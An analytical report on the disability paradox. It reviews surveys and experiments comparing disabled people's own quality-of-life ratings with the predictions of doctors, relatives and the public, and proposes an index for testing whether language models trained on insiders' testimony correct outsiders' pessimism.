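# The disability paradox as a test of whether testimony corrects outsiders' misjudgments

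## What the disability paradox is and how it can test testimony

The disability paradox is the finding that many people with serious, lasting disabilities report a good quality of life, while most people without those disabilities assume that living with them means a poor quality of life. Quality of life means, roughly, how well a person's life is going overall. The finding matters in medicine, where doctors have to guess what life after an injury will be worth to the patient, and in philosophy, where it bears on whether disability makes a life go worse at all.

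In this report, an insider is a person who lives with the condition in question, and an outsider is anyone who does not, including doctors and relatives. If outsiders misjudge insiders' lives, the obvious remedy is testimony, meaning what insiders say and write about their own lives, which others can take as evidence. But testimony may not correct the misjudgments, because people may discount it or never come across much of it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new way to study whether testimony works, because developers train them on enormous collections of text that include writing about disability by both groups.

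Hoppe (2013), in *Chronic Illness as a Source of Happiness*, describes a visit to Sarah, a fifty-seven-year-old former doctor in Dublin who has multiple sclerosis. Sarah spends most of the day in bed, depends on eight carers and cannot feed herself. She said she was pleased with her life. Friends called regularly, and in summer she went out in her electric wheelchair to buy ice cream. She also complained about carers who left the telephone out of her reach and about people who stared. Hoppe left feeling sorry for her and doubting that she was as happy as she said.

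### Albrecht and Devlieger's study

In *The disability paradox*, the usual reference for the paradox, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) asked why so many people whose disabilities are severe and lasting rate their lives as good or excellent, when most observers would not want to live as they do. They held semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people, working from a list of topics but letting the conversation go beyond it. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% reported an excellent or good quality of life.

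That is a slim majority, and an interview study of this size is better suited to finding explanations than to estimating how common an answer is in a population. Although this is the best-known study of the paradox, Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed only disabled people. For outsiders' views, they cited earlier research on public attitudes, in a passage that Hoppe quotes.

Albrecht and Devlieger's explanation was that quality of life depends on finding a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on maintaining harmonious relations with other people and one's surroundings. Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, define "body" as physical function, "mind" as rational and intellectual capacities, and "spirit" as a sense of belonging to some higher order or of having a purpose beyond oneself. According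 to Albrecht and Devlieger, people who reported a poor quality of life had failed to find this balance or had lost it. Hoppe adds that the better reports came from people free of pain, fatigue and loss of control.

Mavaddat and colleagues explored this idea by interviewing 28 people in England who had had a stroke four to six months before. Eight rated their health good or excellent despite significant disability. Seven rated it fair or poor despite little disability, and the other thirteen had little disability and good health ratings. The eight talked about exercises, small daily goals, gratitude, accepting limits and, in some cases, God, while the seven talked more about tiredness, pain and worry. These answers fit the balance account, but partly because the researchers sorted them under Albrecht and Devlieger's own headings. Because the interviews took place at a single point in time,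 the researchers also can't tell whether a balanced outlook makes people feel well or feeling well makes a balanced outlook easier. And they asked patients about their health, which is narrower than quality of life.

Some critics object to the word "paradox". The medical ethicist Tom Koch replied to Albrecht and Devlieger in the same journal with a paper titled *The illusion of paradox* (2000). According to a later Australian study, *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, Koch thought that social support, money, personal perspective or ways of coping could explain the favourable reports. *In the Literature* (2005), an essay in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, argues that the reports are counterintuitive to the generally healthy public, and that the problem is the assumptions behind the researchers' questions. Hoppe agrees,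 and thinks the label reinforces the idea that happiness and disability exclude each other.

They are right to object to the word "paradox", because Sarah's contentment is paradoxical only to someone who already expected her to be miserable. But explaining why insiders report good lives does not show that outsiders expected them to, and the two groups still disagree, whatever the disagreement is called.

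### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on the paradox often confuse two claims. The gap claim is that insiders report a better quality of life than outsiders predict for them. The parity claim is that insiders report a quality of life as good as the one nondisabled people report for themselves. The gap claim would be true and the parity claim false if, to use invented numbers, nondisabled people rated their own lives at 7.8 out of 10 on average, insiders rated theirs at 7, and outsiders predicted 4 for insiders.

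The sociologist Tom Shakespeare, quoted in The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014), states the parity form of the paradox, that disabled people regularly report lives as good as nondisabled people's, and sometimes better. *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (Hiller, 2023) reviews the research and concludes more modestly that disabled people in wealthy countries typically report good lives but on average lower well-being than nondisabled people, with exceptions for some conditions present from birth.

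Hiller also shows how the evidence comes to be overstated. The legal scholars Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger wrote that a massive body of research finds little or no lasting loss of enjoyment among people who become disabled. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes quoted them to support the view that disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it does not by itself make a person worse off. When Hiller went back to the studies, most of the evidence showed only that disabled people live decent or good lives, not that their lives are as good as anyone else's.

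The paradox needs only the gap claim. If parity fails, outsiders can still be badly wrong about how far below parity insiders stand.

How clear either claim is depends on how quality of life is measured. Pols and Limburg (2015), in *A Matter of Taste?*, point out that researchers use "quality of life" to mean very different things. Some ask people for a single grade for their life as a whole. Others use questionnaires such as the EuroQol, which record how well patients function, including whether they have problems in walking about. A wheelchair user will score badly on that item however well their life is going. Comparing insiders' overall grades with outsiders' guesses about functioning would therefore produce a gap simply because the two groups were answering different questions.

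### How a language model learns, and how to ask it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model. They first gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of what they consider harmful. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and after each miss an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model to improve its predictions. Training on billions or trillions of examples produces a "base model", which can continue almost any text in the manner in which it began. A base model need not have one settled estimate of life with paralysis. It may describe that life differently when continuing a surgeon's memoir than when continuing a wheelchair user's blog. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They train it further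 on selected examples and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and developers reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. This feedback can change how a model talks about disability without adding any testimony from disabled people.

Researchers can get a model's estimate of how people rate their lives by asking directly, for example, how blind people rate their lives on average from 0 to 10. They can also use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey respondents, gives the model a short demographic profile, with one line per attribute, and tells it to predict how this specific person would answer a survey question. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) use a looser form, telling the model to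 imagine that it is, for instance, a person with cerebral palsy and to write a social media post introducing itself. Researchers can compare a numerical survey answer directly with human answers, but it is harder to infer a rating from the tone and subject matter of a post.

### The test and the correction index

For one condition and one question, such as satisfaction with life as a whole from 0 to 10, let I be the mean rating that insiders give their own lives, O the mean rating that outsiders predict for insiders, and M the model's estimate for the same people on the same scale. M might equal O, as if the testimony in the model's training text had made no difference. It might equal I or fall between the two. M might also exceed I, which would mean that the model describes disabled lives as happier than disabled people do. This is a real possibility, because Bombieri and colleagues found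 that models' posts were far more cheerful than posts by disabled people on the discussion site Reddit.

A simple ratio puts these outcomes on one line. It is not an established measure, and it does no more than rescale the three numbers. Call it the correction index:

c = (M − O) / (I − O)

The denominator is the distance from the outsiders' prediction to the insiders' report, and the numerator is how far the model's answer is from the outsiders' prediction, measured toward the insiders' report. With invented values of O = 4 and I = 7, an answer of 4.6 is 0.6 of a point along a distance of 3 points, so c = 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. Other answers in the same example give the following values.

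| Model's estimate (M) | c | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | −0.2 | gloomier than the outsiders |
| 4.0 | 0 | the outsiders' estimate |
| 4.6 | 0.2 | a fifth of the way to the insiders |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | halfway |
| 7.0 | 1 | the insiders' report |
| 8.5 | 1.5 | overshoot |

The formula also works when outsiders are too optimistic. If O = 7 and I = 5, a model's answer of 6 scores 0.5, because the numerator and denominator are both negative.

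The index c is undefined when I and O are equal, because the denominator is zero, and it means little when they are close, because a small error in M changes it greatly. An error of 0.3 in M shifts c by 0.1 when the gap between I and O is 3 points, but by 1.5 when the gap is 0.2. If I = 7 and O = 6.8, for example, a model that answers 7.1 scores 1.5 and one that answers 6.7 scores −0.5, although both answers are within a third of a point of I. The index is worth computing only where the surveys have found a gap much larger than their own margin of error.

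A good score can mislead even when the gap is wide. Because c compares averages, a model that gives every disabled person a 7 would score 1 in the invented case while overrating the lives of people who are doing badly. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed many people who did not call their lives good. A model might also reach 7 because it overrates lives in general, without having learned from testimony. One way to check is to have it rate nondisabled people's lives too. If it overrates those by a similar amount, its high estimate for disabled people is not evidence that it has learned anything about disability.

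The index also helps avoid treating every lower satisfaction score for disabled people as an error, a mistake that can follow from the parity claim. Bombieri and colleagues cite a study in which models gave lower life satisfaction when filling in questionnaires as disabled people, and they class this as stereotype. They may be right, but if Hiller is right that insiders report somewhat lower satisfaction than nondisabled people, the models' lower scores could be accurate. A score well below I would count as outsider error, meaning an estimate that misses what insiders report, so I is needed to tell whether the models erred.

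### Why disability suits the test

Researchers have asked both disabled and non-disabled people to rate life with a disability, which nobody has done for most other kinds of experience. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a fact sheet from an advocacy group, reports that 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life average or better, while 17% of emergency staff expected as much.

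Insiders' testimony and outsiders' opinions often appear on the same page. Bombieri and colleagues wanted only insiders' posts from six Reddit forums about disability, but had to filter for them because relatives, doctors and scientists also post there. A model trained on such forums gets both kinds of text, often without labels to tell them apart.

The test assumes that insiders' reports are the right standard, which some researchers doubt. *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, a psychological review of the paradox, concludes that healthy people mispredict life with illness and disability, but also that patients misreport their own well-being. Any error in insiders' reports would also distort the index. Suppose that in the invented case insiders report 7 when their well-being is really 6. A model that answered 6 would be right but score only 0.67, while a model that repeated the insiders' 7 would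 overestimate their well-being and score a perfect 1.

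## Surveys of what disabled people report and what others expect

To compute the correction index, researchers first need insiders' average rating and outsiders' average prediction. They have gathered many figures of both kinds, but in different countries, with different questions and from samples that left out different people. Studies of a single severe condition often find that most people with the condition say they are doing well, but national statistics show disabled people rating their lives lower than nondisabled people rate theirs.

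### Good reports from people with severe conditions

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but paralysed in all four limbs and unable to speak, usually because a stroke has damaged the brainstem. Some can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of the French association for the syndrome. Respondents rated their well-being from −5 (the worst period of their life) to +5 (the best period of their life before the syndrome). Of the 65 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 47 (72%) gave a rating of 0 or higher, and their median rating was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

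The researchers chose this unusual scale because patients using an ordinary one may compare themselves with other patients. Tying both ends of the scale to patients' own memories makes that less likely. However, patients may remember life before the illness as better than it was and so rate their present lives too low.

The 72% figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only 39% of the 168 people invited. Seventy-seven never replied, and Bruno and colleagues excluded another 26 who had left important questions blank. Those 26 had less education and more pain than the people who were kept. The happy share of all 168 would be 28% if everyone missing was unhappy and 89% if everyone missing was happy. The true share is presumably well inside those limits, but the researchers expected most of the biases in their survey to raise the result. For example, patients needed a helper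 to fill in the form and may not have wanted to tell a carer that they were miserable. More than half had also regained some speech, and 70% some movement in their limbs, so many were no longer in the state that outsiders picture.

These patients' answers about dying make their happiness harder to interpret. Fifty-eight per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Even in the happy group only half wanted resuscitation, so someone can evidently call their life good and still not want doctors to prolong it. But only four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wished for it.

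Patients who had been locked in for longer were happier. This could be because people adjust, or because unhappy patients die sooner and drop out of the sample. In a later follow-up, described in the review *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of 39 locked-in patients surveyed in both 2007 and 2013 reported a stable or improved quality of life. But the follow-up could include only people who survived those six years and were willing to answer twice, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations either.

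Stroke survivors also give favourable answers, though about their health. Mavaddat and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own in which over 70% of survivors rated their health good or excellent, most of them with some remaining disability. They approached 45 people for the 28 interviews described earlier. They excluded anyone who had severe loss of language or serious cognitive problems, or who did not speak English. None of the people they interviewed had both significant disability and poor self-rated health, a combination outsiders would expect to be common. Such people almost certainly exist, but they probably declined or the clinic staff never approached them.

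A far larger survey avoids some of these problems but has others. In 2007 interviewers for the Swiss Health Survey telephoned a random sample of the population, and 18,760 people (66%) took part. In *Explaining the disability paradox*, Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues (2012) used the answers to work out which characteristics were linked when all the others were held fixed. They found that poor health ratings were directly linked to trouble with everyday activities such as washing, cooking or shopping, but not to having impairments. Once they knew how well a person managed daily life and what that person's social circumstances were, also knowing the person's impairments did not help them predict the health rating.

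This is weaker support for the paradox than the sample size suggests. Fellinghauer and colleagues counted tiredness, poor sleep and a body mass index over 30 as impairments, so 71% of the Swiss had at least one. Only 16% had any limitation in everyday activities, and those are the people most readers would think of as disabled. A telephone survey also tends to miss people who cannot hear or speak well. The researchers cite an Australian health survey in which only 40% of people with a severe or profound impairment rated their health good or better.

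### Lower averages in national statistics

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. It counts a person as disabled if they have a physical or mental condition that has lasted or will last at least a year and that reduces their ability to carry out daily activities. Its *Outcomes for disabled people in the UK: 2021* gives these averages for people aged 16 to 64 in the year ending June 2021.

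| Question (0 to 10) | Disabled people | Non-disabled people |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Feeling that what one does is worthwhile | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Happiness yesterday | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Anxiety yesterday (higher is worse) | 4.6 | 3.0 |

An average of 6.5 is well above the middle of the scale, so these figures are no evidence that disabled people typically find their lives bad. But the 1.1-point gap in life satisfaction is strong evidence against the parity claim. For comparison, non-disabled people's average fell by 0.2 between the year ending June 2020 and the year ending June 2021, when the pandemic disrupted nearly everyone's life. Government statistics in *The employment of disabled people 2025* (2025) show that disabled people still had lower well-being than non-disabled people in 2024/25, whether or not they had a job.

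But the ONS definition covers a wide range of people. Going by the growth figures in *The employment of disabled people 2025*, the number whose main condition affects their mental health doubled between 2013/14 and 2024/25 to about 2.5 million, roughly as many as have a main condition affecting the muscles or joints. Depression lowers life satisfaction almost by definition, so a gap that includes people with depression probably overstates the gap for blind people or wheelchair users. Disability under this definition is also often temporary. Between 2014 and 2024, an average of 28.7% of the people who met it in one year no longer met it the next.

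Disabled people in the UK also have less money and less security. Peachey and Wallace (2023) report in *Life in the UK* that 48% of disabled people could pay an unexpected but necessary bill of £850, against 65% of non-disabled people. On their overall index, disabled people score 55 out of 100 and non-disabled people score 64. The index includes factors such as trust in government and the quality of local parks, so its scores should not be read as life satisfaction ratings.

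The survey probably overstates disabled people's average satisfaction. It samples households, so it misses people in care homes, many of whom have severe disabilities, and people who are very ill may be less willing to answer. ONS labels results from the related Labour Force Survey "official statistics in development" because of problems with response. If the missing disabled people are less satisfied than those who answer, the true gap is wider than 1.1 points.

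American evidence on health shows a similar pattern. Drum, Horner-Johnson and Krahn (2008) analysed a 2004 US health survey of 303,822 adults and found that people who had an activity limitation or used special equipment rated their health lower, and reported fewer healthy days, than other people did. Among people who gave their health the same rating, disabled people reported more days of poor physical and mental health than nondisabled people. The two groups may therefore use the rating differently, and the difference between their ratings may understate the difference between their lives. The survey measured health, not satisfaction with life, so it provides no American counterpart to the ONS figure of 1.1 points.

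The pattern extends beyond Britain and the United States. Van Campen and van Santvoort (2013) analysed European Social Survey data from 21 countries and found that people with serious chronic disabilities reported lower well-being than people without them.

All these surveys compare different people at one time, so they cannot show whether becoming disabled made anyone less satisfied. Poverty or poor mental health may have come first. Panel studies provide better evidence because researchers question the same people year after year, including before and after some of them become disabled. The psychologist Richard Lucas (2007) found in long-running German and British panels that life satisfaction fell after the onset of a long-term disability and recovered little in the following years. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the view that people adapt fully.

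*An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* uses data from an Australian panel that followed 3,724 people with an existing disability from 2011 to 2021. The researchers scored each person's health every year with the SF-6D, which combines answers about physical functioning, pain, energy, mental health, and social and daily roles. They grouped people by how their scores changed over time. About 33% had high scores throughout and 36.5% had low scores throughout. Another 18.9% started in between and improved, and 11.6% started well and declined. People with psychosocial disabilities were especially likely to be in the low group.

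These figures don't clearly support either an optimistic or a pessimistic reading. The SF-6D gives people lower scores for physical limitations however satisfied they are, so some of the low scores only reflect the disability itself. But some of the high scores may belong to people who recovered. In the high group, people with a single disabling condition had a 34% chance of reporting none the following year, compared with 11% in the low group. The researchers also required at least three years of answers, and about a third of the participants had dropped out by the end. If some of them left because they were dying or seriously ill, the later scores would be too high. Because everyone in the sample was already disabled in 2011, the study can't show how far their health or satisfaction fell when the disability began.

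### What doctors expect

*Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known recent survey of outsiders. The researchers posted a questionnaire, with $50 in cash, to a random sample of US doctors in seven specialties, and 714 replied. They asked whether "the overall quality of life of persons with significant disability" was a lot better, a little better, the same, a little worse or a lot worse than that of people without disability. A combined 82.4% of the doctors answered "a little worse" or "a lot worse".

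The 82.4% conflicts with the parity claim, but whether it reveals any error by outsiders depends on how much worse the doctors thought disabled lives were, which the combined figure doesn't show. A doctor who answered "a little worse" may have been right. If American disabled people resemble British ones, they rate their own quality of life a little worse on average. The figure alone doesn't prove that doctors are prejudiced about disabled lives, though writers often quote it as proof. Other answers in the survey are worrying, since only 56.5% of the doctors strongly agreed that they welcomed disabled patients into their practices.

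Personal experience of disability made almost no difference to doctors' expectations. Among doctors who had a significant disability or a family member with one, 84.0% expected disabled people to have a worse quality of life, compared with 81.7% of other doctors. This could mean that personal experience fails to correct a prejudice, or that people close to disability know that it often brings real losses.

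The weighted response rate was 61%, which is good for a survey of doctors. Even if every eligible doctor who did not reply would have rejected the "worse" options, 569 of 1,225 (46%) would still have chosen one. The true share could also be higher than 82.4%, because doctors who agreed to answer questions about disability may be more sympathetic than average, and some may have given the answer they thought respectable. Iezzoni and colleagues left out rehabilitation specialists and doctors in military and veterans' hospitals, who see many disabled patients and might have answered differently.

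Spinal cord injury allows a closer comparison because researchers asked people with and without an injury much the same question. *Surrogate Wars*, an article on disputes over end-of-life care, reports that 18% of physicians imagined they would be glad to be alive with a severe injury, while 92% of patients with an injury were glad. The article cites Iezzoni and colleagues for these numbers, but their paper does not contain them. The numbers very probably come from a 1994 survey of emergency staff by Gerhart and colleagues, which Iezzoni and colleagues cite. That survey also appears to be the source of the figures in Gill's fact sheet.

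Nonresponse alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 18% and 92%. But the staff were imagining their own future, not predicting patients' answers. The 92% figure also leaves out patients who had died, including any who had refused treatment because they did not want to live with the injury. Being glad to be alive is also a modest standard, since a person can meet it and still find life hard.

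### What relatives and carers report

A proxy is someone, usually a relative or carer, who answers a questionnaire on a patient's behalf. Proxies know the patient and can see their daily life, so one might expect them to be more accurate than a doctor thinking about disabled people in general.

*Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* (Ijezie, Healy and colleagues, 2023) reviews 39 studies and concludes that adults with Down syndrome rated their own quality of life higher than proxies did. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) likewise reports that locked-in patients have a better quality of life than their carers and relatives assume.

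The Down syndrome studies vary more than that conclusion suggests. Only 16 of the 39 used both self-reports and proxy reports. Eleven used only proxies, and the other twelve used only the adults' own answers, four of them with a little help. The quantitative studies used 51 different instruments, including tests of fitness and memory, so there is no single figure for how much the two kinds of report disagree. People whose speech or understanding is most limited also often can't complete a questionnaire, so proxies have to describe them. If those people's lives are also harder, proxies' average ratings will be lower even if every proxy is right.

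*Proxy and patient reports of health-related quality of life* (Roydhouse, Gutman and colleagues, 2018) used a US survey of people recently diagnosed with lung or colorectal cancer. 5,460 patients answered for themselves, and 1,011 proxies, mostly spouses and children, answered for patients who could not. The questionnaire scored physical and mental health separately, on scales where the American average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Patients averaged 40.2 for physical health and 50.7 for mental health, while proxies' ratings averaged 33.6 and 44.7.

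A difference of about six points is large enough to matter to doctors, who often treat five as the threshold. But the patients whom proxies described were older than those who answered for themselves, and more often had incurable cancer. Roydhouse and colleagues adjusted for age, education, cancer stage, other illnesses and more, and the difference shrank only to 5.8 points. Proxies could be gloomy, or equally, patients too ill to answer could have been worse off in ways that medical records and a list of illnesses do not capture.

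Studies in which a patient and a proxy both rate the same patient are better evidence on this point, and in cancer studies of this kind, proxies underestimate patients' quality of life only slightly. So much of the six-point difference is probably due to differences between patients who needed a proxy and those who didn't. The survey's 51% response rate is a further reason for doubt. On this evidence, relatives who know a particular patient make much smaller errors than emergency staff imagining a spinal cord injury.

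### How health services put a number on a state of health

Health services measure how bad a disability is so that they can compare treatments for different illnesses. They multiply years of life by a health-state value, which is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Ten years at a value of 0.6 count as six quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). Curing someone in that state for those ten years gains four QALYs. Saving the life of someone who will stay in that state for ten years gains six, compared with ten for someone in full health. A lower value for a disability therefore makes curing it look more worthwhile and keeping disabled people alive look less worthwhile.

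Researchers usually obtain these values by time trade-off. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks the respondent to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer offers a shorter life in full health as an alternative, and changes its length until the respondent finds the two equally good. If x years in full health seem as good as ten years in the described state, the value of the state is

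v = x / 10

so a person who would accept seven healthy years gives the state 0.7. Some respondents would rather die at once than spend any time in the state. For them the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones, and looks for the number of healthy years x that the respondent thinks equal to the whole twenty. The value is then (x − 10) / 10, which is negative when x is below ten.

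*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) uses the method to value every health state that the EQ-5D-5L, the newer version of the EuroQol questionnaire, can describe. The questionnaire has five levels of difficulty in each of five areas (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression), which makes 3,125 possible states. Interviewers asked 1,200 UK adults to value ten states each, covering 102 states in all, and the researchers estimated the rest with a statistical model. The worst state, with extreme problems in every area, had a value of −0.567. By the formula, a person who gave it that value would find about 4.3 healthy years as good as ten healthy years followed by ten in the worst state.

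The 1,200 were members of the general public, chosen to match the population in age, sex, ethnicity and social class. Agencies in England, Australia, Canada, France and the Netherlands recommend using the public's values. The usual justification is that taxpayers fund the care and should have a say in how it is shared out (Elliott and Tsuchiya, 2022, *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?*). Critics reply that most people cannot properly imagine living in poor health. Sweden's agency for medicines and dental care instead prefers values from people who are in the health state being valued.

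Patients usually value their own health state more highly than the public values a description of it. According to Elliott and Tsuchiya, the size and even the direction of the difference depend on the kind and severity of the health problem, where researchers recruit patients, and the valuation method.

Elliott and Tsuchiya's own study found insiders who were no more favourable than outsiders. It used data from 802 members of a UK internet panel, aged 18 to 65, who had repeatedly chosen between two imaginary lives that differed in length and health problems. People with severe or extreme pain valued lives with pain about as highly as similar people without it did. People with severe or extreme anxiety or depression likewise valued lives with those problems about as highly as similar people without them did, but they considered pain worse than other people did. Elliott and Tsuchiya argue that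 this group has no special knowledge of pain, so the difference must lie in what they care about. If so, an agency that adopted insiders' values would be favouring some people's preferences over others', and could not defend the choice simply by saying that insiders know more.

The study is small for its purpose. Few people on the panel had serious problems, and people too ill to take online surveys were missing altogether, so the study could have missed a real difference in how people value their own condition. The UK value set has a similar weakness, because 92% of its interviews took place by video call. The public also includes many people who are not outsiders. Nearly one in four working-age people in the UK meets the official definition of disability, so some of the people who valued the health states were presumably living in them. The difference between patients' and the public's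 values is therefore not a clean measure of outsiders' error.

### The reported gap and the expected gap

The ONS figures show a reported gap of 1.1 points between non-disabled people (7.6) and disabled people (6.5). None of these surveys measured the gap that outsiders expect on the same scale, so the two cannot be compared directly. The ONS asked people only about their own lives, and Iezzoni and colleagues asked doctors for a comparison in words.

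We can still work out what different expectations would imply. Suppose outsiders correctly believe that non-disabled people average 7.6 and expect disabled people to score lower by some amount. The amounts below are invented, except for 1.1, which matches the reported gap.

| Gap outsiders expect | Their prediction for disabled people (O) | Reported average minus prediction (I − O) |
|---|---|---|
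| 0.5 | 7.1 | −0.6 |
| 1.1 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

An outsider in any of these rows could truthfully tell Iezzoni and colleagues that disabled people have a worse quality of life, though the one in the first row is too optimistic about disabled people, the one in the second is exactly right, and the one in the last is badly wrong. The 82.4% who gave that answer could include all three, so this figure can't be used as the O that the correction index requires, even though people cite it more often than any other for what outsiders think.

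The figures for spinal cord injury show that outsiders can be very wrong about at least one condition, but they cannot be converted into points on the scale either. They record how many people reach a threshold, and that number can change a great deal when the average hardly moves. If nearly all patients rated their lives 5 out of 10 and nearly all staff predicted 4, a threshold of 5 would separate the two groups almost completely, although their ratings differed by only one point.

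Surveys that miss the unhappiest disabled people also make pessimistic outsiders look more mistaken than they are. If including care-home residents and others whom the ONS does not reach would lower the disabled average from 6.5 to 6.2, the reported gap would grow from 1.1 to 1.4 points, and an outsider who expected a gap of 2 would be wrong by 0.6 instead of 0.9.

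## Experiments on why the two groups disagree

Surveys can show that outsiders expect worse lives than insiders report, but not why. Healthy people may misjudge how an illness affects a person's life, patients may overstate how well they are doing, the two groups may mean different things by the same score, or they may have different conditions in mind. Outsiders are clearly wrong only in the first case, so the cause of the gap matters as much as its size. Most of the experiments on the cause come from one circle of American researchers around the doctor Peter Ubel and the economist George Loewenstein.

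### The focusing illusion

People who are thinking about one feature of a life tend to overrate its effect on the whole, a mistake psychologists call the focusing illusion. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in *Does living in California make people happy?* (1998), which did not study disability. They asked students in the Midwest and in southern California to rate either their own satisfaction with life or that of a similar student in one of the two regions. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied, but those who rated someone else expected Californians to be more satisfied. Their other answers suggested that they had given too much weight to the climate and cultural opportunities.

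People could misjudge disability in the same way. A sighted person who imagines blindness thinks about not seeing, and hardly at all about friends and meals, which blindness would leave mostly unchanged. But the California study can't show how much of the disability gap comes from this, since blindness changes far more of a person's life than sunshine does.

Baron, Asch and colleagues (2003), in *Effect of Assessment Method on the Discrepancy between Judgments of Health Disorders*, tested whether people without a disorder misjudge it because they think only of what it damages most. In web experiments, people rated the severity of common disorders such as acne and arthritis. Those who had a disorder tended to rate it as less severe than those who did not. The researchers also had people rate several attributes separately, and combined these ratings into a weighted average. If the explanation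 were right, considering each attribute in turn should have brought the ratings of people without the disorder closer to those of people with it. The difference did not shrink, and may even have grown.

This is evidence against the focusing illusion, but it isn't decisive, because someone who rates acne attribute by attribute is still thinking about acne. The illusion comes from forgetting the parts of life that have nothing to do with acne.

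### Dialysis patients and neglect of adaptation

Outsiders may also underestimate adaptation, the recovery of well-being as a person's habits, skills and goals adjust. If they imagine the first weeks of an illness and assume that the misery lasts, their predictions will be much too low. To test this, researchers need to know how patients really feel. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) gives several reasons why a patient's overall rating may not be accurate enough. Patients depend on carers and may not want to sound like complainers. They may cope by dwelling on the good parts of their lives. People also give too much weight to the best moments when they remember an experience, so patients could rate a mostly dreary week too highly because of a few cheerful hours.

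Riis and colleagues therefore measured mood as it happened. They studied 49 people with kidney failure who had haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, for about three hours three times a week. They paired each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. All 98 carried a palm-sized computer for a week. For most of them, it beeped at a random moment in every 90-minute period of the day. They tapped one of five buttons to rate their mood just before the beep, from very unpleasant (−2) to very pleasant (+2). Patients answered 39 times on average and healthy people 43 times.

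Before and after that week, participants also estimated what share of their time they spent in each of the five moods. The researchers turned these estimates into an average:

m = 2a + b − d − 2e

Here a, b, d and e are the shares of time spent in very pleasant, slightly pleasant, slightly unpleasant and very unpleasant moods, and neutral time counts as zero. For example, a person who expects to feel slightly pleasant 60% of the time, neutral 20% and slightly unpleasant 20% would score 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

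At the end, everyone read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated what their own moods would be if they lived that way. The researchers told most of the healthy people to imagine that they had been on dialysis for at least a year. Patients also estimated what their moods would have been if they had never had kidney disease.

| Average mood (−2 to +2) | Patients | Healthy people |
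|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Typical week, estimated beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| The same week, recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Typical week, estimated afterwards | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The healthy people expected dialysis to make their average mood unpleasant, but the patients' average mood was pleasant. The healthy people expected a mood 1.05 points lower than in their own typical week, while the recorded difference between the groups was 0.13 points. That difference was not statistically significant, but a sample this size can't prove that patients are as happy as healthy people. Going by the test statistic that Riis and colleagues report, the true difference could be as large as 0.3 points, which is still less than a third of what the healthy people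 expected.

The patients made a similar mistake in reverse. They thought that without kidney disease they would average 1.16, far above the 0.83 that healthy people recorded. So they knew how they felt, but they apparently overestimated how much the disease had changed it. These patients may have been unusually cheerful people who would have averaged 1.16 in good health, and matching on age and education can't rule that out. However, Riis and colleagues have a simpler explanation, which is that patients imagine the relief of getting well and assume it would last.

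Momentary reports deal well with the worry about memory, because patients only have to notice how they feel at that moment and the researchers do the averaging. Patients recalled their week almost perfectly. Their overall reports were no higher than the moods they had recorded, so memory did not inflate them. Healthy people remembered their week as worse than it was. Keeping up a brave face 39 times in a week is also harder than doing so once in an interview, though some patients may manage it.

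Momentary reports are less helpful for determining whether patients use the rating scale differently from healthy people. A patient whose standards have dropped might choose "very pleasant" for a moment that a healthy person would call only slightly pleasant, and Riis and colleagues say they can't rule this out. But for this to explain the whole result, patients would have to call moments pleasant that healthy people would call unpleasant, which is a much bigger change.

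The method also measures only part of quality of life. In *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury*, Graham and Naci (2021) distinguish experienced well-being (how good or bad a moment feels) from evaluated well-being (a person's later assessment of such moments). The beeps measured experienced well-being, but a person can be in a good mood most of the day and still have lost work that mattered to them. Riis and colleagues also asked about satisfaction with life as a whole at a tenth of the beeps. Patients averaged 1.1 and healthy people 1.3 on a scale from −3 to +3, again not a significant difference.

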